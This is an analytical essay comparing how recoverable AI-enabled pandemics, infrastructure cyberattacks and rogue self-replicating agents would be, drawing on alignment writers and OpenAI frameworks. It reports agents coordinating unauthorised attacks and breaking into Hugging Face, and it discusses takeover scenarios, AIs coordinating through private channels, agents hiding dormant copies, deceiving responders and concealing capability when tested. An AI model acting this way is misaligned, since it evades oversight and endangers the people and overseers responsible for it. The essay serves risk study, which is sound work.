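# How recoverable are the worst outcomes of AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue agents?

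## What it means for a disaster to be recoverable

Companies' tests of their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models repeatedly cover three kinds of catastrophe to which AI could contribute: a pandemic from an engineered disease, cyberattacks that shut down essential services, and AI agents (programs that pursue a task by taking actions on their own) that escape human control. Each could do enormous harm, but they may differ in whether people could recover. After some disasters, people can still work out what went wrong, repair part of the damage and take more care the next time, while others may leave no chance to do so. Whether people could recover is a separate question from how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill.

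### The three outcomes

The pandemics considered here begin when someone releases an engineered virus or bacterium that spreads from person to person. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the risk into a hazard (an AI model with dangerous capabilities), an event (someone releases the pathogen) and a consequence (mass injury and death), and classifies it as deliberate human misuse. The model supplies expertise that the attacker lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also notes that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. Once released, the pathogen can spread and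 evolve without anyone's help, but it does not plan.

In an attack on infrastructure, attackers get into the computers that run power grids, water systems and communications, and they stop those services or damage the equipment. Most of the harm to people is indirect, as when hospitals lose electricity or towns lose clean water. The attackers may be criminals or states, and AI does a growing share of their work. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no known case of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, and it described humans giving strategic direction while AI handled technical subtasks. That description was out of date by October, when Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, cited an incident in which agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure set up a message board, shared discoveries about vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorised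 attacks on outside systems.

Rogue agents are working copies of an AI system running where nobody has authorised them. They multiply, as pathogens do, and they can also plan. Through autonomous replication, an agent obtains money and computers, runs copies of itself and keeps going without human help. Crawley and Tanaka count the population as growing only when a new active system joins it and can help to add more, so copying a file is not enough. A person might set such agents loose on purpose, or an agent might begin on its own initiative, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats these as separate threats. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in the third quarter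 of 2025 were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. Those results are more than a year old, and the field changes quickly.

### The first critical try

Much of the argument about recoverability in AI goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "first critical try". Yudkowsky has long argued that AI much smarter than people would, on the current path, kill everyone, and he set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He uses "alignment" there to mean little more than getting a powerful AI not to kill everybody. The third item on his list is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try at running a system of dangerous intelligence, because a failure at that level "kills everybody on Earth and then we don't get to try again".

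Yudkowsky's claim is about the number of attempts. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, through the usual process of science. He separates the shortage of tries from the shortage of time, since a deadline would be a difficulty even with unlimited safe retries, and so would having only one try with unlimited time to prepare. He grants that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. The difficulty arises when they run a stronger one, because nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone.

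Readers have often taken Yudkowsky to be claiming more than this. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, complained in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often moves from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything from experiments before then". Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky denied ever having said that people should solve the problem by theory alone. He suggested "the Irretrievability Problem" as a name that might be harder to misread.

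The later post is clearer about scale. Yudkowsky argues that a project can contain hundreds of recoverable errors and still be critical as a whole, so pointing to those errors does not show that the whole project is recoverable. A country can lose many skirmishes and learn from each, but it can lose the war only once. France had studied the First World War closely and spent years building the Maginot Line fortifications. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had allowed for, and France fell before it could use the lesson.

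Calling a try "critical" also does not imply any particular probability of failure. Every crossing of a busy road is a critical try for a pedestrian, and nearly all pedestrians reach the other side. One reader replied under the 2026 post that humanity will face several critical tries, one at each new level of AI capability, each with some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. This reader thinks that preparation with weaker systems changes those chances substantially. The remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn in advance.

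Yudkowsky coined the phrase for superhuman AI. Applying it to pandemics and power failures means asking what made the failure he imagined critical. The deaths would be terrible in themselves, but the failure would be critical because nobody would be left to try again.

### What people mean by "irreversible"

People call a disaster irreversible in at least three different situations, and only one of them makes a try critical.

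Sometimes nobody can remove the cause of a disaster. The coronavirus behind COVID-19, for example, is now endemic, meaning that it circulates permanently in the population. Laboratories can still study it and update the vaccines, and doctors can still get better at treating it.

In other cases nobody can undo the damage, most plainly when someone dies. If a patient dies because of a hospital's mistake, the outcome is final for the patient, but the hospital can still recover by holding an inquiry and changing its procedures, which may save the next patient.

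Even a small fault can be unrecoverable if it disables the means of repair. The Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in 1976, could receive software updates by radio, so engineers on Earth could correct faults they had not foreseen. Yudkowsky's 2026 post recounts that in November 1982 they sent an update meant to make better use of the ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna then pointed the wrong way, so the lander could not receive the small amount of code that would have corrected the fault.

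A failure forecloses correction when it destroys the people, institutions or control needed to put the mistake right. A disaster can do a great deal of permanent damage without doing this.

Even the Viking failure was critical only for that one mission. NASA still had its engineers and launch sites, and it later went back to Mars. Whether a try is critical therefore depends on whose try it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about control, which it defines as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A town whose water supply fails has lost control of something vital, but the rest of the country can still send tankers and engineers, whereas humanity as a whole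 has no one outside it to send help.

According to the same paper, staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so correction can fail at any of these steps. The Viking engineers could sense that something was wrong and decide what to do about it, but they could not intervene. A society might lose its ability to sense if its communications failed, or its ability to decide if its government did. Mass death is one way to break the loop, but it can also break while most people are still alive.

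### The worst realistic outcome

The useful comparison is between worst realistic outcomes, the most severe results that serious analysts consider physically and practically possible. People can always imagine a worse disaster, such as a disease that infects everyone before anyone notices and then kills them all, or a permanent global power cut. These scenarios are critical because their inventors made them so, and we can learn little from them about the actual hazards.

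Analysts disagree about how severe a disaster could realistically be, and they disagree most about AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead within the same second, and he presents it as a lower bound on what a superhuman system could do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others do not because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

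The word "catastrophic" is too broad to separate recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones. Chin applies it to risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks are the subset that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Many events could kill millions of people without coming close to either outcome.

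Extinction ends all correction. Collapse, meaning the breakdown of states, industry and trade across most of the world, does not do so by itself, because there are survivors. Whether they would have the knowledge and organisation to rebuild is an empirical question. Permanent disempowerment could end correction with few or no deaths. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that if regaining control from AI were impossible, the result might be extinction, but it might instead be a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, lasting indefinitely. A death toll is therefore a poor guide to recoverability, and humanity might recover even from a disaster that killed half of all people.

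The standard definition of loss of control covers both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". People may recover in the first case but not in the second. Gruetzemacher makes this the first division in his scheme for handling such incidents, with response plans for the extremely costly cases and prevention as the only useful work on the impossible ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses softer wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both humans passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

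A decisive strategic advantage is a narrower concept, a position from which an AI or group of AIs could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Gruetzemacher takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Such an advantage and loss of control can each occur without the other. Agents copied onto a few hundred stolen machines would be out of control but might have no prospect of overpowering anyone. An AI could also hold a decisive strategic advantage while following every instruction it received, and human survival would then depend on its continuing to do so. Companies have at times listed autonomous replication itself among the abilities that call for safeguards, although it falls well short of such an advantage.

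### A simple model of growth and correction

The simple model below illustrates how speed affects whether a disaster is recoverable. It does not forecast any real event.

Suppose a harm doubles every T days. It could be infected people, or computers running rogue agents. People notice it after D days, by which time it has grown by a factor of

2^(D/T)

Responders then begin to remove some fraction of the harm every day. The disaster is recoverable if they begin removing harm faster than it grows before it reaches K, the level at which the capacity to respond is gone.

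If a harm doubles every 3 days and people notice it after 30 days, it has already doubled ten times, so 100 cases have become about 102,000. Without a response, the total grows by 26% a day, so responders must remove about 21% of all cases daily to contain it, meaning to hold the total level. If they remove 25% a day, the total halves about every 12 days and takes four months to return to 100 cases. If they remove 37% a day, it takes one month. Eradication means continuing until no cases remain.

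Suppose also that the response breaks down at ten million cases. Unchecked growth from 100 cases gets there in about 50 days, and the time left after detection depends heavily on when detection comes:

| Noticed after | Growth by then | Cases, starting from 100 | Days left before ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 32 times | 3,200 | about 35 |
| 30 days | 1,024 times | 102,400 | about 20 |
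| 45 days | 32,768 times | 3.3 million | about 5 |

Detecting the problem a day sooner gives responders one extra day, and doubling the number of cases they can handle gives them three, regardless of how many resources the doubling takes.

Crawley and Tanaka work out a fuller version for AI agents. In their basic model, the population grows when the chance that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the average number of agents that a success adds, exceeds the fraction of agents lost over the same interval. To use invented numbers, if a success adds two agents and a fifth of the population disappears each interval, the population grows when more than one attempt in ten succeeds. This condition doesn't depend on the population's size as long as the agents work separately.

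If agents collaborate, however, larger groups succeed more often, which creates a critical population size. The population grows rapidly above that size and shrinks below it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. A fixed doubling time would miss that growth may accelerate as numbers rise, and that a population pushed below the threshold might shrink without further effort from responders. As acknowledged simplifications, the model assumes that computing power and other resources never become scarce and that the same fraction of agents disappears whatever the population size. In practice, a larger population might be easier to detect.

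The doubling model also omits the slowdown in epidemics as they run out of people to infect. It treats harm and the capacity to respond as separate, although sick nurses and engineers cannot go to work. The model fits attacks on infrastructure worst. When attackers black out a grid, most of the damage arrives at once and does not have to double. The outcome then depends on how quickly crews can restore power compared with how long people can manage without it.

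The model's largest omission is an adversary that adapts. Gruetzemacher contrasts accidental loss of control, which stops once somebody breaks the links between the systems driving it, with adversarial loss of control, in which an intelligent opponent works against the response. Contained agents might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or use deception and persuasion to avoid removal. If responders relax containment before they have dealt with the threat, they have to start over. Such an opponent could lengthen D by hiding, lower K by attacking the responders, and change its methods so that a removal rate of 25% a day in the first week falls to 5% in the second.

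## The view that only an AI takeover ends the chance to correct

An opponent that adapts makes any disaster harder to contain, but on one view only a sufficiently powerful AI opponent can make a disaster impossible to correct. A virus can kill millions of people and a cyberattack can leave a country without electricity for weeks, but neither the virus nor the broken grid can deliberately obstruct the response. An AI that had decided to take over would try to stop people from responding, and it might succeed. Nobody quoted in this section states the view in full, but Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith each supply part of the argument.

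### Why an opponent matters

In disasters such as pandemics and power grid collapses, people can fail repeatedly and still be able to try again. If a vaccine fails, researchers can try a different one, because the virus may evolve but doesn't deliberately attack their laboratory. If a crew makes a mistake while restarting a power grid and the grid collapses again, the crew loses time but can start over.

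On this view, humanity could recover from a pandemic or blackout that kills millions, even if it took a long time. If survivors needed two centuries to rebuild, the loss would be appalling, but their descendants could still work out what had happened and guard against a repeat.

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could block every attempt at correction, and it might well try to. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reasons to seek power over them if the agents' objectives were faulty, because power is useful for nearly any objective. People who regained control might switch the AI off or change its goals, so it would also have reason to stop them from regaining control. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is dangerous and hard to clean up but does not resist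 the cleanup. Waiting two centuries would not help if the AI could hold its position for just as long.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says AI systems are much more likely to deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity than humanity is to kill itself with destructive physical technologies. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI takeover would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He lists these as points of agreement without arguing for them, so they are better evidence of what a well-informed critic of Yudkowsky believes than of how the hazards compare.

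By the same reasoning, people could survive the escape of a weak agent. It might hide, lie and copy itself, but people who failed to catch it could try again as long as it could not overpower them. That depends on how strong the agent is compared with everyone who opposes it, which could change if they left it alone for long enough.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith later proposed that the first critical try comes when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, human survival depends on what AIs choose to do rather than on what they are able to do. People might not know when they had reached that point. There may be no sharp point, since any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and that probability might rise gradually with each new system. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AIs would have to act, and how closely together.

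In the **unilateral** kind, one AI could take over without help from any other. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine such a takeover in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) summarises the story in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. An AI named Sable secretly steals its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and runs an unmonitored copy. It then gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves.

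Carlsmith thinks people might avoid this kind of advantage altogether, and should try to. No single system could take over if the rest of the world stayed strong enough relative to each one. That would require spreading power widely, including power from AI, and continually improving defences. This would be hardest if one system started far ahead or could improve and copy itself very quickly. Kraus similarly thinks a superintelligence might face billions of other highly capable AI agents and billions of people, all with reasons to stop any one agent from taking over.

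Relying on other AIs for protection could, however, create a **coordinated** advantage, in which several AIs could take over if they all worked together. For example, one company's AI might defend networks against AI hackers, another's might supervise assistants whose work people can no longer follow, and a third's might control part of an army. Each would help to keep the others in check, but together they might be able to overpower everyone else. Carlsmith considers this more likely to arise than a unilateral advantage. The AIs would have to be able to coordinate, so people could try to deny them private channels of communication. This may be difficult, given that agents set up their own message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure.

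AIs with a **short-term correlated** advantage would not need to communicate. If a war or natural disaster weakened governments, AI systems at many companies might each conclude that an attempt to gain power had become more likely to succeed. One AI's open rebellion could also prompt others to act, because they might want a share of the winnings or expect tighter controls if the rebel lost. A takeover that required every AI to act at the same instant would be very unlikely, but the danger grows as the period in which they could act and still succeed gets longer.

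In the **long-term correlated** kind, the attempts can be much further apart. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory and establishes itself on server farms in one country, and six months later an unrelated agent does the same in another. Neither has to know the other exists, and they might even compete. If this happened often enough, and people failed to contain the agents in between, humans could end up with no power even though no agent had taken over. Carlsmith thinks this is easier to prevent than the short-term kind, because people are much more likely to deal with one escape before the next if they have six months rather than a few days.

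Scattered rogue agents could therefore reach either kind of correlated advantage even if none of them could take over alone. If they found ways to communicate, they might reach a coordinated one as well. Which kind of advantage they have depends partly on how one counts agents. Carlsmith treats copies as a single agent if they share an origin and are working towards the same outcome in the world. Ten thousand copies of one model pursuing the same aim would count as one agent spread over many machines, which might have a unilateral advantage even if no individual copy was a threat. Copies that each cared only about their own survival would be separate agents.

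People could survive any one weak agent's escape but still be overwhelmed by the combined effect of a hundred. The claim that people can survive such escapes therefore holds only if they remove escaped agents faster than new ones get out and establish themselves.

### How much people can learn beforehand

If an AI takeover is the one failure nobody can learn from, preventing it depends heavily on what people learn from lesser failures first. Yudkowsky doubts that they will learn enough. One defender of his position, commenting on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compared his critics to someone who is asked whether selling paintings will cover the rent and replies that it brings in money.

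Yudkowsky's example of learning that fell short is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. It lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines, then exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody had reproduced eleven months of weightless leakage on the ground. Without the earlier learning, the mission would probably have failed much sooner.

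He thinks AI is worse in this respect because people can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill them. A system that reasons well will know whether it is still too weak, and it may behave differently once it isn't. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Another commenter pointed out that a dummy can replace an astronaut in a test flight because the rocket can't detect that it is being tested, while a capable AI may well work it out.

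Christiano expects the weaker systems to be much more informative. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase. He also doubts that an AI could hide great ability for long. Training selects for impressive results, he argues, so a system able to do something extraordinary will have had predecessors that did something slightly less impressive. He adds that researchers can study in advance how a model might pretend to be aligned, and that AI can speed up their work well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

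He concedes, though, that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but doesn't make the science much harder.

The alignment researcher Sam Marks took a similar position in a comment on Christiano's essay. He suggested that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise. Marks also wrote the 2026 reply to Yudkowsky's post, in which he predicted several critical tries. For him, preparation includes alignment research on weaker models, strengthening society's defences and getting as much useful work as possible out of AIs that are still safe to use. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker models, how well they use the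 time, and how closely those models resemble the stronger ones. He expects the dangerous rounds to end either in catastrophe or in a handover to AIs that can manage the situation from then on.

A lot could depend on preparation because risk accumulates over repeated rounds. If, to use invented numbers, there are five rounds, each with an independent 10% chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, humanity has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through all of them. If preparation cuts the risk in each round to 2%, that chance rises to about 90%. A more pessimistic commenter noted that two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, make at least one failure more likely than not.

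Marks described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as quantitative and said that the post had not changed his mind. Kraus says the assumption that most needs defending is that there is a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones able to cause a point of no return. If abilities rise smoothly, methods that work on one generation have a better chance of working on the next. But gradual progress alone is not enough. One commenter imagined someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and so first tests a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. Those tests are reassuring only if there is some reason to think that the small bombs would reveal the danger in the large one.

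We can't tell from historical analogies how much of what people learn in less dangerous conditions will carry over to more dangerous ones. Carlsmith's example of people getting something complicated right the first time is the Moon landing, which followed years of practice in less dangerous conditions, but NASA later lost the Mars Observer.

### Critical tries without an AI

Yudkowsky himself appears to accept that some problems outside AI also allow only one critical try. Under his 2026 post, a reader asked whether people get only one shot at stopping an asteroid about to arrive, extreme global warming, or a conspiracy of genetically engineered humans who turn out to be very intelligent psychopaths. A reply that seems from the context to be Yudkowsky's agreed that the asteroid was such a case. It said that it would be hard for warming to kill literally everyone, but that a runaway methane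 release that turned Earth into another Venus "would be legit irretrievable". It added that the engineered humans could be a one-shot problem, as any real war is, though probably an easier one than AI.

One reader instead defined a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. By that definition, an approaching asteroid usually sets a deadline without making any one attempt critical, since launching one mission to deflect it doesn't stop anyone from launching another. A plan that relies on a shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody can test the shield until the asteroid arrives. Several readers thought that people would have many chances to deal with warming, because they can cut emissions, remove carbon and change course over decades. The chance of an unrecoverable climate catastrophe also seems small. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length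 Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes Halstead's best guess that the indirect risk of existential catastrophe from climate change is around 1 in 100,000.

Even if the asteroid and the runaway methane are unlikely, they expose a weakness in the view. Neither has goals or resists anyone's efforts, but if either killed everyone, nobody would be left to try again. So anyone who argues that a disaster is recoverable because it involves no adversary also has to assume that enough people survive, and can still communicate well enough, to recover.

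The assumption that survivors could rebuild needs evidence in the case of an engineered pathogen. A disease might kill nearly everyone and leave the survivors in groups too small and scattered to run a laboratory, keep machinery working or hold on to what earlier generations knew. Even if the pathogen then died out for lack of people to infect, the survivors might be unable to rebuild. Christiano judges disempowerment by AI to be much more likely than self-destruction by physical technologies, but this compares the probabilities of the two outcomes and leaves open whether a pathogen could make recovery impossible.

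Pandemics and blackouts can also have adversaries, because the people who cause them may attack again. Someone who has released one pathogen may have another ready, and attackers who have broken into a power company can return while crews are repairing the damage. A defender of the view can reply with Carlsmith's claim that nobody today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. That is somewhat reassuring about attackers who want to rule, but those who only want to destroy do not need to take over anything.

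AI could also weaken the reply, because a small group might no longer need many human helpers. If such a group used AI systems to seize permanent control, everyone else would lose the chance to correct the mistake, even though every AI had done as it was told.

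## The view that releasing anything that copies itself is already too late

A second view places the point of no return much earlier than an AI takeover, with a separate one in each domain. On this view, a disaster can become impossible to correct even without an intelligent opponent, because nobody can call back something that copies itself once it has got out. The view is easiest to find in writing about AI agents, but the reasoning applies at least as well to pathogens.

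### Growth without further help

Most harmful acts end when someone stops the person responsible, but a pathogen that spreads from person to person can keep causing harm because each patient can infect others. Even if police arrested the person who released it that same afternoon, cases would still rise. If an AI model had supplied the expertise, its developer could withdraw the model, which might stop the next attacker but would not help the people already infected or those they were about to infect.

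An agent capable of autonomous replication would be just as hard to call back once it was paying for its own computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It could do so because those models ran on computers it controlled. If the agents had already set up copies on machines rented elsewhere, the pause would not have affected those copies.

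This argument doesn't apply to most cyberattacks. Someone who breaks into a power company usually has to keep working to do more harm, by finding the next machine and choosing what to shut down. If defenders cut off the attacker's access, the attack stops, though the company still has to repair the damage. The exceptions are worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it spread by itself to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate.

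One argument for drawing the line at release is that a few people can prevent the harm before then, such as the staff of one laboratory or the managers of one AI company. Afterwards, health agencies in every country or the owners of millions of computers have to respond, and the pathogen or program can keep spreading wherever they don't. They also start after the harm has already multiplied. Eradication has a poor record too. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and it took them until the late 1970s, although they had a vaccine from 1796.

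### The argument about replicating agents

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, applies this reasoning to AI. It uses "adaptation" to mean an agent's ability to change so as to avoid detection and shutdown. The post claims that once an agent is replicating with full adaptation outside anyone's control, the point of no return has passed.

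The author first considers whether an agent can earn enough to pay for the computer it runs on. Suppose a suitable computer costs $1 an hour to rent. An agent that reliably earns $1 an hour without help can keep going indefinitely, and one that earns more can pay for copies. The author thinks the change from dying out to multiplying could be very sudden. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that starting a new copy takes $24, a day's rent in advance. An agent earning 99 cents an hour slowly runs out of money. At $1.10 an hour it saves the $24 in ten days, and at $2 an hour it does so in one. If every copy does the same, the population doubles every ten days at $1.10 an hour and every day at $2. A small increase in earnings can therefore turn a population that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

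The author expects the number of agents to level off eventually. One reason might be that copies competing for the same paid work would drive down their own earnings. Even so, the author thinks the remaining agents could be "like an endemic virus that is hard to shut down".

The comparison with a virus depends on how hard eradication would be. Responders would have to clear every place an agent could hide. The author argues that by the time anyone looked for such agents, people would have shared the underlying model over file-sharing networks, and nobody could delete every copy. Cloud companies could restart all their machines, but agents might lie dormant on private computers, and anyone who had kept the model could launch it again. Shutting down the internet would disrupt the deliveries that keep cities fed.

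The decisive release might therefore come before any agent was running. If a company published the weights of a sufficiently capable model, or a thief leaked them, the author thinks many people could turn the model into a replicating agent. For this reason, the author considers openly published models a severe threat and wants a non-proliferation treaty.

These points show at most that the agents would be permanent. The author's case that they would also cause a loss of control relies on natural selection. Agents that are better at surviving leave more copies, so the population should become more capable and more inclined to preserve itself over time. The post cites a simulation of evolution in which playing dead evolved as a way to avoid elimination. The author argues that selection would act on goals as well as abilities, and that the agents would end up competing with people for energy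 and space. The post gives a 60% probability that full adaptation would trigger a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

The author also concedes that early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them if they disrupted society enough, but is unsure that governments would respond more competently than they did to COVID-19. In the author's view, the first agents able to replicate would not necessarily cause extinction. Those that could copy themselves but not fully adapt might even do more good than harm, in which case people would keep racing to build better ones. The author is most uncertain whether a convincing warning would come before the point of no return.

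The argument is persuasive partly because it defines a fully adapted agent as one that can reliably avoid detection and resist shutdown, which is nearly the same as saying that people cannot remove it. It is harder to tell whether real agents will become that capable before people learn how to find and remove less capable ones.

It is less certain that permanent agents would go on to take over. Selection requires inherited differences, and exact copies of a model have none, so the agents would have to alter themselves or the software around them. Selection would then favour whichever versions left the most copies. Those could be ever more powerful agents, but they could also be agents that need little computing power, attract little attention and do too little harm for anyone to hunt them down. The viruses that cause common colds are very successful without being very dangerous. Meanwhile,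 people would be using their own AI to improve their defences, and the author expects good uses of AI to advance alongside bad ones.

### What OpenAI means by "irremediable"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a related idea. The company gives a capability its closest attention if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An outcome meets the last criterion if people feel its severe harms at once, or if those harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

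The word "or" makes this criterion broad. An attack that did immediate damage could qualify even if engineers repaired everything within a month. "Irremediable" also describes the harm itself, so a disaster could meet the criterion even if later correction remained possible.

OpenAI applies the criteria to three categories, each with a High and a Critical threshold.

| Category | High | Critical | Harm feared at Critical |
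|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering of a biological one unaided | Millions of deaths, with few defences available to society |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Catastrophe caused by one actor hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself |
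| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months | Risks that emerge too fast for oversight, including risks to human control |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it had specified those safeguards.

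OpenAI and the forum post differ on what makes an outcome irreversible. OpenAI describes self-improvement as "potentially irremediable" because AI capabilities might accelerate in ways that are hard to track. It made autonomous replication and adaptation only a Research Category, a subject for further study, because it considered its account of how self-replicating agents could cause severe harm not yet mature enough.

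OpenAI has not treated even a Critical threshold as a point of no return. On 1 September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had become the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The thresholds measure what a model could do or help someone do, and having those capabilities does not by itself cause a catastrophe.

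In August, after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might reach Critical, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, OpenAI used the same three categories in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). By then its strongest public model had reached at least High in all three, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

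### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

OpenAI uses much lower figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements and published in May 2026. The risks of severe harm it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it also reflects the company's own evolving practices. OpenAI (2026) still calls that older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

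Harm on the scale of either set of figures would fall far short of ending people's ability to correct their mistakes. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and investigators have used such crashes to make flying safer. The NotPetya cyberattack cost about ten times the billion-dollar figure. The Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths is far higher, but COVID-19 killed millions of people, and scientists developed vaccines while it spread. Even ten million deaths, which is within the range OpenAI fears at its Critical biological threshold, would be about one person in 800 worldwide.

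The governance framework's definition of loss of control is similarly broad. It covers being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it includes anything an AI does on its own that would count as theft if a person did it. An agent that stole a few thousand dollars could therefore meet the definition, even if its developer switched it off an hour later. The highest of the framework's three tiers is closer to the forum post's concern, since its examples include a model that can gain resources and expand despite active countermeasures. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

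Low thresholds make sense for a company or government that wants to act well before a disaster threatens civilisation, but they are poor evidence of the point at which recovery becomes impossible.

### Living with what nobody can recall

The main reply to this view is that people already live with many self-copying things they can never take back. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and descendants of the virus still circulate. Influenza still kills hundreds of thousands of people in a typical year, but scientists track new strains and manufacturers update the vaccines. The computer worm Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008 and kept turning up on neglected machines for years, but people could still repair computers and use the internet.

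In the growth model described earlier, a harm that levels off below K, the level at which the response breaks down, may be permanent but survivable. If K were ten million rogue agents, for example, a population that stayed at one million could be a lasting expense, much as fraud is now. The forum post's author also expects numbers to level off. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether selection would later make the agents numerous or capable enough to overwhelm the response.

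Influenza and Conficker don't show that we could recover from every release of something that copies itself. We can study only releases that left survivors, so historical examples will always look survivable. Conficker also couldn't invent new ways to spread when defenders blocked the old ones, but a capable agent might. Influenza does evolve, but existing immunity and updated vaccines have limited the damage. An engineered pathogen could be far deadlier, and might do too much harm to recover from before it ran out of people to infect.

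The history counts against the general claim that it is already too late once anything able to copy itself has been released. Some releases could still be bad enough to prevent recovery, depending on how far they spread, how much harm they do and how well people respond. Weeks before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited, but the patch protected only computers whose owners had installed it.

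## The view that preparation decides what is survivable

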